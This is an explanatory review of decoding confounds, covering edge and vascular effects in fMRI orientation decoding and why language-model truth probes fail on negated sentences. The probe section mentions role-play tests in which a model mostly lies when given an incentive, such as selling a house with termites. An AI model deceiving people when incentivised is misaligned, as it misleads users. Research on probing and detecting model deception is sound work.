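Freeman and colleagues had considered the possible effect of the edge in 2011. In their main experiment, the ring extended from 4.5° to 9.5° from the centre of gaze, and its contrast faded over 1° at each border. For a control experiment, they blurred the borders much more, so that the contrast rose from zero at 2° to its maximum at 7°, then fell to zero at 12°, the edge of the screen. Each fade was wider than two cycles of the stripes, and the picture had no visible edge.

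The radial map still appeared with the blurred picture. The correlation between preferred orientation and angular position was 0.36, compared with 0.52 in the main experiment. Freeman and colleagues thought the correlation probably dropped because the blurred picture had less contrast overall, which weakened the signal. The control therefore seemed to rule out the edge as the source of the map.

But a change in contrast is enough to cause vignetting, and the contrast of the blurred picture changed almost everywhere. It was full at only one distance from the centre and faded radially on either side, as it does at the border of a ring. A gradual fade spreads energy less far in the Fourier transform than a sharp edge does, but it affects more of the picture. Weaker vignetting could have caused the drop in correlation just as easily as a weaker signal could.

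Roth and colleagues tested this with rings and wedges whose contrast varied smoothly as a sine wave, without edges. These produced about as much vignetting as rings and wedges with sharp edges. In their reply to the reviewers, they accepted that vignetting had dominated the results of their earlier papers.

### Is there a signal without the frame?

Vignetting may not be the only source of the signal. In *Edge-related activity is not necessary to explain orientation decoding*, Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues (2017) worked out which part of a ring-shaped grating each voxel responded to, then measured how well they could decode orientation from each part. Decoding worked across the whole grating. Carlson, whose simulation had started the discussion, co-wrote the paper.

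Kriegeskorte made a similar point about Kamitani and Tong's original study. Their ring was wider than the one Freeman and colleagues used and came within 1.5° of the centre of gaze, where receptive fields are small. Voxels representing the interior of that ring may not have responded to its borders.

Roth and colleagues answered that a voxel can respond weakly to things far outside its estimated receptive field. A voxel may respond to the edge even when no response is detected, and a decoder can combine many responses that are individually too weak to detect. They gave this as a reason why even a grating that filled most of the visual field could not settle the question. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the vignetting account very hard to refute with gratings, because every grating on a screen has a border.

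Vignetting also complicates the finding by Alink and colleagues that neighbouring voxels can have opposite preferences. Their pictures contained boundaries between tiles as well as circular borders. Roth and colleagues point out that such boundaries should produce a mixture of radial and tangential preferences, as Alink and colleagues observed. Kriegeskorte, a co-author of the Alink study, agreed that the reasoning made sense and proposed simulating the effect to find out how strong it would be. Opposite preferences are still evidence against a purely radial map, but they are weaker evidence against vignetting.

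Haynes and Rees's result with gratings that people could not report holds whether or not the decoder used the edge of the picture, because V1 must have responded to some difference between the pictures, even if it was in how the stripes met the frame.

### Orientation in responses to photographs

In *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) used photographs instead of gratings. Their data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 different photographs over 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner. The voxels were 1.8 mm wide. With so many pictures, the researchers could fit a detailed model to each voxel and estimate how much of its response came from orientation.

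They compared two models. Both pass a photograph through filters tuned to different orientations and spatial frequencies, take the output from the part of the picture that the voxel responds to, and predict the voxel's response as a weighted sum. The full model has a separate weight for each combination of orientation and spatial frequency. The constrained model first adds the outputs across orientations, so it has weights only for spatial frequency. It can still reproduce vignetting, because its input is the whole picture, including every change in contrast, but it cannot represent a preference for orientation.

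| | Constrained model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Can represent orientation preference | No | Yes |
| Parameters per voxel | 8 | 57 |
| Mean variance explained in held-out data | 3.10% | 3.11% |
| Median variance explained in held-out data | 2.12% | 2.04% |

The median was slightly higher for the constrained model, so by this measure adding orientation did not improve the predictions. But the full model has 57 parameters, so it is more likely to fit noise, especially in voxels with a weak signal, which makes its predictions for new pictures worse. Roth and colleagues found that the full model's advantage grew with the quality of a voxel's signal (a correlation of 0.24), and that orientation did improve the predictions in the better voxels.

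The preferred orientations also changed smoothly across the visual field. They matched a radial pattern better than a uniform preference for vertical, and better than a pattern in which each voxel prefers vertical or horizontal, whichever is closer to its angular position. The radial pattern fit best 2° to 4° from the centre of gaze. The signal was weaker closer to the centre, so the lack of a clear radial preference there is weak evidence that none exists.

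Vignetting can still affect results obtained with photographs. These photographs were square, so their borders were vertical at the sides and horizontal at the top and bottom. By the earlier reasoning, these borders would favour horizontal stripes at the sides and vertical stripes at the top and bottom, which is a radial preference in all four places. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the researchers removed the effect of the borders.

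They subtracted the constrained model's predictions from each voxel's responses, then fitted the full model to what was left. The resulting radial map was nearly identical to the original. They also fitted the full model to the predictions themselves. If vignetting had produced the radial map, this second fit should have reproduced it, but the preferred orientations showed no organised pattern.

This is good evidence that V1 responses carry orientation at the scale of voxels. Like the weak first feature in the two-feature example, the target was present, even if decoders trained on framed gratings relied mostly on the frame. However, the subtraction removes only the frame effects that the constrained model includes. In their 2018 paper, Roth and colleagues described another possible source of frame effects that the model leaves out, called asymmetric surround suppression. Stimulation around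 a V1 neuron's receptive field reduces its response, often more strongly at the ends of the receptive field than at the sides. A neuron near a border receives less surrounding stimulation and can respond more, and a circular border could also produce a radial bias this way.

Roth and colleagues also discuss an earlier study of natural images in which adding orientation to spatial frequency did not improve decoding. They argue that this result is compatible with theirs, because decoding depends on many voxels jointly and the earlier study fitted its models differently. Roth and colleagues did not train a decoder, so their study does not show how much a decoder would gain from the radial map or from columns.

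### The same effect in single neurons

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus*, found an effect similar to vignetting in individual neurons in mice, so vignetting is not just a result of averaging neurons in a voxel. The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps direct eye and head movements. Some researchers had reported that its neurons form orientation columns, while others had found none.

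The team showed awake mice moving gratings inside a circle and recorded the responses with calcium imaging, in which active neurons fluoresce more brightly. Orientation-selective responses formed a ring in the colliculus that matched the edge of the circle, and the preferred stripes were at right angles to the edge. A larger circle produced a larger ring. When the grating filled a square, two preferred orientations at right angles to each other dominated, and turning the square by 45° shifted both by about 45°.

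Liang and colleagues then recorded the same neurons while covering either the left half or the bottom half of the grating, which put a vertical or a horizontal edge through the neurons' receptive fields. They followed 205 neurons that responded to stripes of a particular orientation, largely regardless of the direction of motion. Most preferred horizontal stripes when the edge was vertical, and the same neurons tended to prefer vertical stripes when the edge was horizontal. Another 79 neurons, which were selective for the direction of motion, were less likely to change their preference much.

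This could explain the conflicting reports of columns. A study that used a dome-shaped display covering almost all of the mice's visual field found no columns for direction, whereas the studies that found columns had used smaller screens. Neurons with receptive fields near the same edge of a screen would share a preference because of that edge. But the effect doesn't occur everywhere in the visual system, since Liang and colleagues saw nothing similar when they imaged neurons in mouse V1.

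They interpret the responses as part of how the colliculus marks conspicuous places in a scene. In another experiment, they put one grating inside another, and neurons at the boundary responded more strongly the more the motion of the two gratings differed. The response to the edge is therefore what a researcher studying an animal's attention wants to measure, and it is a confound only for someone trying to measure a fixed preference for orientation.

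Later modelling supports the link with human fMRI. *Orientation Maps in Mouse Superior Colliculus Explained by Population Model* simulates neurons with no orientation selectivity and reproduces the main features of the mouse maps for different frame shapes. With a diamond-shaped frame, however, the measured preferences were more scattered than the simulated ones. *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* compares this approach with the vignetting model of human V1, which is also selective for spatial frequency but not for orientation.

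## How much of the decoded signal comes from blood vessels?

The explanations based on columns, a radial map and the edge of the picture all concern how neurons respond. But fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and some of those changes happen in veins several millimetres from the active neurons. If a vein responds more to one orientation than another, a decoder can use that difference.

### How veins affect the scan

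Active tissue receives extra oxygenated blood, which flows from the capillaries into small venules and then into larger veins that carry it to the surface of the cortex, so the BOLD signal changes along the whole route. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022) describes how veins amplify the signal, displace it, and make it stronger towards the cortical surface than the neural activity warrants. In a standard 3-tesla scan, the signal spreads over an estimated 2 to 4 mm, according to *Vascular contributions to pattern analysis* (Thompson, Correia and Cusack, 2011).

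The blood vessels' share of the signal depends on the type of scan. Deoxygenated blood is weakly magnetic and distorts the magnetic field around the vessel. The scanner's signal comes from hydrogen nuclei in water, which rotate at a rate set by the local field. Near a vein, their rates differ slightly, so they drift out of step and partly cancel each other's signal. Most fMRI studies use gradient-echo scans, which record this loss around vessels of every size. A spin-echo scan adds a radio pulse halfway through that turns each nucleus's lead into an equal lag, so the nuclei begin to drift back into step.

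Suppose a water molecule near a large vein rotates 5 Hz too fast. In a gradient-echo scan that records the signal after 30 milliseconds, the molecule is 54° ahead at recording. In a spin-echo scan that records after 72 milliseconds, it is 65° ahead at the halfway point. A pulse then puts it 65° behind, and it catches up by the time the signal is recorded. The errors cancel because the field around a large vein changes gradually with distance, so the molecule stays in nearly the same field throughout. Around a capillary, the field changes over such a short distance that the molecule drifts through different field strengths. If its average error falls from 5 Hz in the first half to 1 Hz in the second, it makes up only 13° and ends 52° behind.

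A spin-echo scan removes most of the signal around large veins and keeps more of the signal around capillaries, which are closer to the active neurons. At 3 tesla it still picks up some signal from the blood inside large veins.

### What veins could do to a pattern of columns

Veins might only blur the neural pattern by mixing signals from columns with different preferences. If so, removing the veins' signal should improve decoding.

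But veins could also create a pattern that a decoder can read. *Mechanisms underlying decoding at 7 T* (2010) proposes this for ocular dominance columns, which are about 1 mm wide in human V1 and contain neurons that respond mainly to one eye. A vein that drains more left-eye than right-eye columns responds more to the left eye, just as a voxel does if it contains more left-eye columns. The vein may also pass through several voxels and give them all the same preference, which produces a pattern coarser than the columns. Smoothing would only slightly weaken this pattern, so a decoder that still works after smoothing could depend indirectly on columns.

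Kriegeskorte, Cusack and Bandettini made a related argument in 2010 that each voxel samples the surrounding tissue in its own irregular way. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Voxel + venules = multipronged sensor of fine-grained pattern information?* describes their simulation, which used a drawing of the vessels in a slice of human cortex. Blood moved at 0.5 mm per second through capillaries and 5 mm per second through venules. The simulated voxel was 1 mm wide and recorded every tenth of a second. At first, its signal reflected the activity of its own tissue. By the ninth recording, blood could have travelled about 0.4 mm through capillaries or 4 mm through venules, and the signal reflected several separate patches around the voxel. The model was two-dimensional and simplified the paths of capillary blood to straight lines, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how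 strong it is in a real scan.

Both proposals need only chance differences in what each vessel drains, but Justin Gardner suggested in 2010 that the vessels might follow the functional organisation of the cortex. Columns with the same tuning are often active and need oxygen at the same time, so a shared blood supply would combine and amplify their signals. Some evidence links vessels to function. *fMRI at High Spatial Resolution* notes that the main input layer of V1 has a denser blood supply than other layers. Vu and Gallant (2015), in *Using a novel source-localized phase regressor technique*, cite studies of the rat's whisker area in which the grouping of small vessels matched the grouping of neurons. Neither finding shows that veins in human V1 drain columns of one orientation.

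### Spin echo at 3 tesla

If veins create the pattern, whether by chance or because of how they are organised, suppressing their signal should make decoding worse. Thompson and colleagues tested this with 14 people but excluded three who moved too much. On each trial, participants saw a horizontal or vertical grating, heard a low or high tone, and pressed a button with their index or middle finger to report whether the pair matched a rule. The same scans could therefore be used to decode orientation from V1, tone from primary auditory cortex and finger from primary motor cortex. Participants had separate gradient-echo and spin-echo sessions, with voxels 3 mm and 2 mm wide.

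With gradient echo, a linear classifier decoded each target above chance from its own region but not from the other two. With spin echo, it decoded none of them. The two types of scan also differed significantly in every region. Thompson and colleagues concluded that at 3 tesla the information comes mainly from larger draining veins.

However, spin-echo scans also have a lower contrast-to-noise ratio: the response to a stimulus is smaller relative to the noise. A classifier could fail for that reason alone, even if the capillaries carried the same pattern. Suppose a decoder is 65% accurate and its scores are normally distributed. Halving the signal relative to the noise lowers accuracy to 58%, and cutting it to a third lowers it to 55%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance with 11 people. The spin-echo response peaked earlier than the standard response curve in the analysis. When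 Thompson and colleagues used a better-fitting curve, tone decoding with 3 mm voxels came close to significance (p = 0.054), which hints at such a weak signal.

They argue that better equipment or more data would help both types of scan, so the difference should remain. That is probably true, but the difference could be caused by either the loss of the veins or the extra noise. One test would be to add noise to the gradient-echo data until a stimulus is equally detectable in both scans. If orientation could still be decoded from gradient echo but not from spin echo, noise would be a much less likely explanation.

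Orientation decoding in V1 also improved as Thompson and colleagues smoothed the gradient-echo data more heavily, up to a width of 8 mm, while heavy smoothing made tone and finger decoding worse. The orientation signal was apparently coarse, as we would expect from biased drainage. But they showed the gratings in a ring, so a radial map or vignetting could also have produced a coarse signal. The vascular account is compatible with those explanations, because the signal from a vein can reflect the neurons' response to the edge of a picture as well as to the stripes.

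### Decoding the stimulated eye at 7 tesla

Spin echo does work on a stronger scanner. For *Multi-resolution classification analysis of ocular dominance columns obtained from human V1* (2008), Shmuel, Raddatz and colleagues scanned three people at 7 tesla with 0.5 mm voxels while stimulating one eye at a time. They could identify the stimulated eye more than 80% of the time from either spin-echo or gradient-echo scans, even using less than a cubic millimetre of cortex. In the gradient-echo data, grey matter and blood vessels carried about the same amount of information. They expected the vessels to contribute more at 3 tesla, which agrees with Thompson and colleagues' conclusion. The results are strong evidence that veins are not the only source of the decoded signal at 7 tesla, but weaker evidence about orientation, which has narrower columns.

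In *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI*, Haenelt, Chaimow and colleagues (2026) tried to separate local neural signals from those of veins by cortical depth. Signals from the two eyes enter V1 mainly in layer 4C, slightly below the middle of the cortex, and begin to mix above and below it. A decoder that relies on local neural activity should therefore be most accurate near that layer. Veins carry blood towards the surface, so a decoder that relies on signals from veins should be more accurate nearer the surface.

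Haenelt and colleagues scanned five people at 7 tesla with 0.8 mm voxels, using gradient echo, spin echo and VASO (vascular space occupancy), which measures changes in blood volume and should be less sensitive to large veins. Each person had two sessions with each method, and a separate classifier was trained at each of 11 cortical depths. With all three methods, the classifiers identified the stimulated eye above chance at every depth. Accuracy was highest with gradient echo and lowest with VASO. It rose from the deepest layers towards the surface and, with gradient echo and spin echo, levelled off around the middle. None of the methods produced the expected peak near layer 4C. Haenelt and colleagues concluded that large veins were the main source of information in all three.

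The depth profiles are good evidence that large vessels contributed, but weaker evidence that they contributed most. Ocular dominance columns were visible in all five participants' activity maps, so the classifier could have used them too. The choice of data also favoured veins, because the classifier used the 200 points in V1 whose activity, averaged over all depths, best distinguished the eyes. Such points are likely to be where the signal is strong, often near a large vein. When the researchers chose the points from the deepest level instead, VASO accuracy peaked slightly below the middle, about where layer 4C should be. They treat this result as exploratory because they had only five participants.

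The classifier also identified the stimulated eye from gradient-echo activity in V2 and V3, two neighbouring visual areas that have no ocular dominance columns. It could have done so by detecting colour or brightness, because one eye had seen red dots and the other green dots that were nearly twice as bright. Haenelt and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may have affected decoding in V1 as well.

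In *Spatial scale and distribution of neurovascular signals underlying decoding*, Larsson, Harrison and colleagues got a similar result with the same grey gratings for both eyes, so colour cannot be the whole explanation. They scanned five people at 3 tesla with 3 mm voxels, and the stimulated eye was no harder to decode from V2 and V3 than from V1. In some participants, voxels tended to prefer the eye on the opposite side of the head, which produced a coarse pattern. The patterns in V2 and V3 also resembled the pattern in V1, which suggests that they originated there. V2 has no ocular dominance columns, so successful decoding from an area does not show that the area has them.

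Larsson and colleagues also looked for a sign of biased drainage. Ocular dominance columns form stripes up to several centimetres long, whereas patches of a single orientation rarely extend beyond 1 mm. A long vein is therefore more likely to drain mostly one eye's columns than mostly one orientation's, so if veins were the only source of the decoded signal, the stimulated eye should be easier to decode than the orientation. Decoding accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. This is some evidence against veins being the only source, although Larsson and colleagues point out that many other things affect decoding accuracy.

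### Veins and the size of category areas

Differences in veins can also affect conclusions about larger brain regions. The parahippocampal place area (PPA) responds more to pictures of places than of objects, and the fusiform face area (FFA) responds more to faces. Earlier studies usually found both areas to be larger in the right hemisphere, and some people seemed to have no left FFA. Veins also tend to be larger on the right, so Vu and Gallant measured both areas in four people at 4 tesla, with and without the signal from large veins.

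They used a part of the data that most studies discard. A gradient-echo scan records the strength of the signal (its magnitude) and the average angle of the rotating nuclei (its phase). A stimulus changes the phase only around large veins, so Vu and Gallant used changes in phase to estimate how much of a voxel's response came from a vein:

corrected signal = magnitude − r × phase

Both signals are standardised, and r is the correlation between them in a separate scan. If a vein is about as wide as a voxel, the field errors on its two sides cancel within that voxel, leaving little change in phase. Vu and Gallant therefore searched each voxel and its six immediate neighbours for the phase signal that best matched the central voxel's magnitude signal.

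After the correction, the right PPA lost 38% of its voxels, the left PPA 14%, the right FFA 16% and the left FFA 6%. The difference between hemispheres, calculated as (R − L)/(R + L) from the numbers of voxels on the right and left, went from an average of 0.09 to −0.15 for the PPA. This means the right PPA went from about 20% larger than the left to about a quarter smaller. The change was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 0.11 and 0.14, so neither average is clearly different from zero. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that veins exaggerate the size of the right PPA, but weak evidence that the left PPA is really larger. The FFA remained larger on the right.

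The correction also removes some information that comes from neurons. A vein in the right PPA presumably responds more to places because some of the tissue it drains does, so a voxel that drops out after the correction may still contain neurons that respond more to places. The vein's signal is valid evidence that brain activity distinguishes places from objects. But it confounds claims about which hemisphere, visual area or cortical layer represents the difference, or how finely, because the signal's position and width depend partly on the route the blood takes.

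## Why do truth probes fail on negated sentences?

Early truth probes learned from sentences that almost never contained the word "not". An affirmative sentence such as "Paris is in France" is true when the city and country match, so a probe can succeed by detecting either truth or this simpler property. In "Paris is not in France", the names still match, but the sentence is false. Adding "not" reverses the relationship between matching and truth, which makes it an easy way to test which one a probe detects, much as changing the frame was for orientation decoders. The probes of 2022 and 2023 did badly on this test.

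### Three ways to build a truth probe

A language model predicts the next words, and these depend partly on whether the previous statement was true. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" may well go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to go on to discuss the other planets. For this reason, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) expected a model's activations to carry information about truth, and in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* they trained a classifier to extract it.

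They collected 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they turned tables of facts into true sentences ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by using a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

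The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers. It took the 4,096 activations from one layer of the language model and returned a number between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With OPT-6.7b, the best of the five layers they tried gave an average accuracy of 71%, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. With the newer LLaMA2-7b, the average was 83%. When they put a few labelled examples in OPT's prompt and asked it about a new sentence, accuracy was only 54%. Testing on a held-out topic guards against cues specific to one topic, but nearly all the sentences in every topic were affirmative, so the test could not reveal a confound that the topics shared.

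Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probe is simpler. It subtracts the average vector for false sentences from the average vector for true ones. Like the classifier, it needs labels, so it can only learn from sentences whose truth the researcher already knows.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does without labels. It starts from contrast pairs, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Exactly one sentence in each pair is true, and CCS looks for a probe whose outputs have this property. Call the probe's output p⁺ for the affirmative sentence and p⁻ for the negated one. Training minimises the average of two losses added together:

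consistency loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that always returns 0.5. The confidence loss rules this out, because it is zero only when one of the two outputs is zero. The table gives the loss for several possible probes, assuming that half of the affirmative sentences are true.

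| What the probe does | p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | chance |
| Calls everything false | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Reads truth | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Detects "not" | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last two probes have the same perfect loss, so the training objective doesn't favour detecting truth over detecting the word "not". To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations of the affirmative and negated sentences separately before training, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation to make the two groups look alike.

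The confidence loss also rewards extreme outputs. A probe that returns 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce it to 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that training pushes the outputs to these extremes regardless of how confident the model is. At best, CCS can recover which statements a model treats as true, but not how confident the model is in them.

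Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80%. CCS averaged 85% on the best model but 62% on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the design now common in chatbots, which predicts text one token at a time.

### Negated facts in LLaMA 30B

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the supervised classifier for LLaMA 30B, Meta's 60-layer model. They added a seventh dataset about capital cities, read the activations at layers 52, 56 and 60, and kept the best of ten probes for each test. They then negated sentences from two of the topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and used them to test probes trained only on the affirmative datasets.

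| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, with other negations in training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, with other negations in training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

A probe that tracked truth equally well in both kinds of sentence would have stayed near 82% on the negated facts. A probe unaffected by "not" would have dropped to about 18%, because all its correct answers would become wrong. The probes scored 37% to 41%, which is between the two but below the 50% expected by chance. Their output therefore depended more on something that "not" doesn't change than on truth.

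To see whether more training data would help, Levinstein and Herrmann then trained probes on all seven affirmative datasets, including the original facts, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. When they tested these probes on negated facts, accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

This is good evidence about those probes but weaker evidence about what LLaMA 30B represents. The seven affirmative datasets contain about 16,000 sentences, so the 550 negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data. A probe that ignored "not" could still label most of the training set correctly.

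### How CCS came to detect "not"

To test CCS, Levinstein and Herrmann paired the scientific facts and company sentences with their negations. The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the results reported in detail, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across training runs. CCS does not determine which end of its scale means "true", so researchers can swap the labels if a probe scores below 50%, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

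The average outputs show how a probe could have a low loss but poor accuracy. At layer 60, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. At layer 56, the averages were 0.99 and 0.01, and accuracy was 57%. About half of the sentences in each group were true, so a probe that detected truth would have averaged about 0.5 for both groups. These two probes had learned to detect negation instead. At layer 52, the averages were 0.39 and 0.60 and accuracy was 50%, so that probe had found some other feature that satisfied both losses.

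These failures occurred even after normalisation, possibly because normalisation equalises the mean and spread of each activation but not the relations between activations. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 equally often, and they always match in affirmative sentences and always differ in negated ones. Each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so normalisation changes nothing. But their product is +1 for every affirmative sentence and −1 for every negated one. A linear probe can't compute this product, but a small neural network can approximate it, and the detailed results came from a network with a hidden layer of 100 units. This may not be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from the other versions they tried.

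The CCS probes failed because their outputs depended only on whether a sentence contained "not", while the supervised probes failed because their outputs depended mostly on the rest of the sentence.

### A truth direction that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the supervised failure with two directions in activation space. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Their model of an activation vector is

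activation = μ + τG + τpP

where μ is the average vector for the topic. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. The product τp is +1 whenever the sentence would be true without "not", so P carries the information that a probe reads if it ignores negation.

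To see what happens in training, suppose the activation has only two numbers, with μ = (0, 0), G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2), so that the polarity-sensitive part is twice as strong as the general part. Every activation is then (τ, 2τp).

| Sentence | Activation | Score after affirmative training | Score after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
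| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

If we train a difference-in-means probe on the two affirmative sentences, the difference is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which has the same direction as (1, 2). The score is therefore the first number plus twice the second. The probe gets both affirmative sentences right and both negated ones wrong, so its AUROC on negations is 0. If we train on all four sentences, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The second number cancels, so the probe recovers G and labels every sentence correctly.

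In this example, a difference-in-means probe gets negated sentences right only if more than 37.5% of its training sentences contain "not". With 3%, the weight on the second number falls only from 2 to 1.88, and the probe still gets every negated sentence wrong. Other classifiers need fewer negated sentences because they give more weight to examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. We therefore can't use this calculation to work out how many negations Levinstein and Herrmann's neural networks would have needed.

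The general direction G was present in the example even when the probe scored zero. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise argues that probes across the field may fail to generalise because training did not find a general truth direction, even though the model has one.

To test their model, Bürger and colleagues used six topics and the negated version of each. They read the activations of LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, where true and false sentences were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group. They used least squares to estimate G and P from five topics, then tested each direction on the sixth. G separated true from false sentences, whether affirmative or negated. P was accurate on affirmative sentences but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones, as the equation predicts. The same structure appeared in LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B.

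Bürger and colleagues also checked how many directions they needed. They averaged out the differences unrelated to truth, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the data varied most. With affirmative sentences alone, one direction accounted for about 60% of the remaining variation. Adding negated sentences made a second direction important, but adding sentences with "and" or "or" did not produce a clear third. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along G but not along P. This is why they describe the space with G and P instead of one truth direction for affirmative sentences and another for negated ones.

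The practical remedy had been known since 2023, when Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated sentences about cities to the training data improved a probe's accuracy on other datasets, with most of the gain on negated Spanish translations. Opposites without the word "not" also worked. In their two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons using "larger than" and "smaller than" exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish translations. In both cases, the added sentences reverse a feature that would otherwise always go with truth.

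Bürger and colleagues built a probe called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) and compared it with logistic regression and CCS. TTPD scores a sentence along G, adjusting the score for length and the threshold for polarity.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated sentences on unseen topics | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Sentences with "and" or "or" | 75% | 70% | 70% |
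| Clear lies and truthful replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

TTPD, logistic regression and CCS all learned from equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. On unseen topics, ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD, so the balanced data were enough to solve the negation problem. CCS scored 82% even though it learned from pairs of affirmative and negated sentences, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's test, so training on such pairs doesn't inevitably produce a probe that detects "not".

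TTPD's advantage on role-play is less secure. In these scenarios, the model played characters such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, and it mostly lied when it had an incentive to. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the incentive. Bürger and colleagues checked the replies in which the model was honest despite an incentive to lie. TTPD classified 90% of them correctly, but there were only six.

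### Does the failure come from the probe or the model?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a different reply to Levinstein and Herrmann. They argued that less capable models represent truth inconsistently across negation, and that in a capable model even a simple probe trained only on affirmative sentences will generalise to negated ones. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences about one topic and tested them on negated sentences about the same topic, using six topics and eight of Meta's Llama models.

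| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 of 6 |

From the 13B chat model onwards, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well. This suggests that the model mattered more than the choice of classifier. But with so few models, it is hard to separate the effect of capability from that of other differences, since the larger models were mostly newer too.

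Bao and colleagues also used a weak criterion for success. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5, so a probe could pass by ranking true sentences above false ones only slightly more than half the time. Suppose G has strength 1, P has strength 0.9, and the two activations have independent noise with standard deviation 1. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative sentences would then have an AUROC of 0.97 on those sentences and 0.58 on negated ones. It would pass even though it relied almost as much on the feature that flips as on truth.

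One of their own controls also suggests that a score slightly above 0.5 means little. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random values and trained probes to separate true from false affirmative sentences about animals. The difference-in-means probe scored 0.58 and the neural-network probe 0.52, so both would have passed the 0.5 threshold on a model that had learned nothing. With the trained weights, all four kinds of probe scored 1.0, which is good evidence that they were reading something the model had learned.

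The count of topics is therefore evidence of a trend, but it does not show a point at which the problem disappears. It also does not directly explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their model, LLaMA 30B, is from an older generation and was not among the eight models.

### Where negation stands now

More recent work has found that the answer depends heavily on the layer. The two-number example shows why. If the strength of G stays at 1 and the strength of P varies, a truth direction learned from affirmative sentences is (1, P), and one learned from negated sentences is (1, −P).

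| Strength of P | Angle between the two truth directions | Affirmative-trained probe on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127° | All wrong |
| 1 | 90° | Cannot separate true from false |
| 0.5 | 53° | All right |

Marks and Tegmark found that, in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences about cities separated in one direction if they contained "not" and in the opposite direction if they didn't. The two directions were roughly at right angles around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the early layers represent something like a close association between a city and a country, and that later layers represent a more abstract property closer to truth.

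Measurements across all the layers of a newer model support this account. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative sentences about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means they ranked almost every false sentence above every true one. Probes in the middle layers generalised well to negated sentences, even though their training data contained none.

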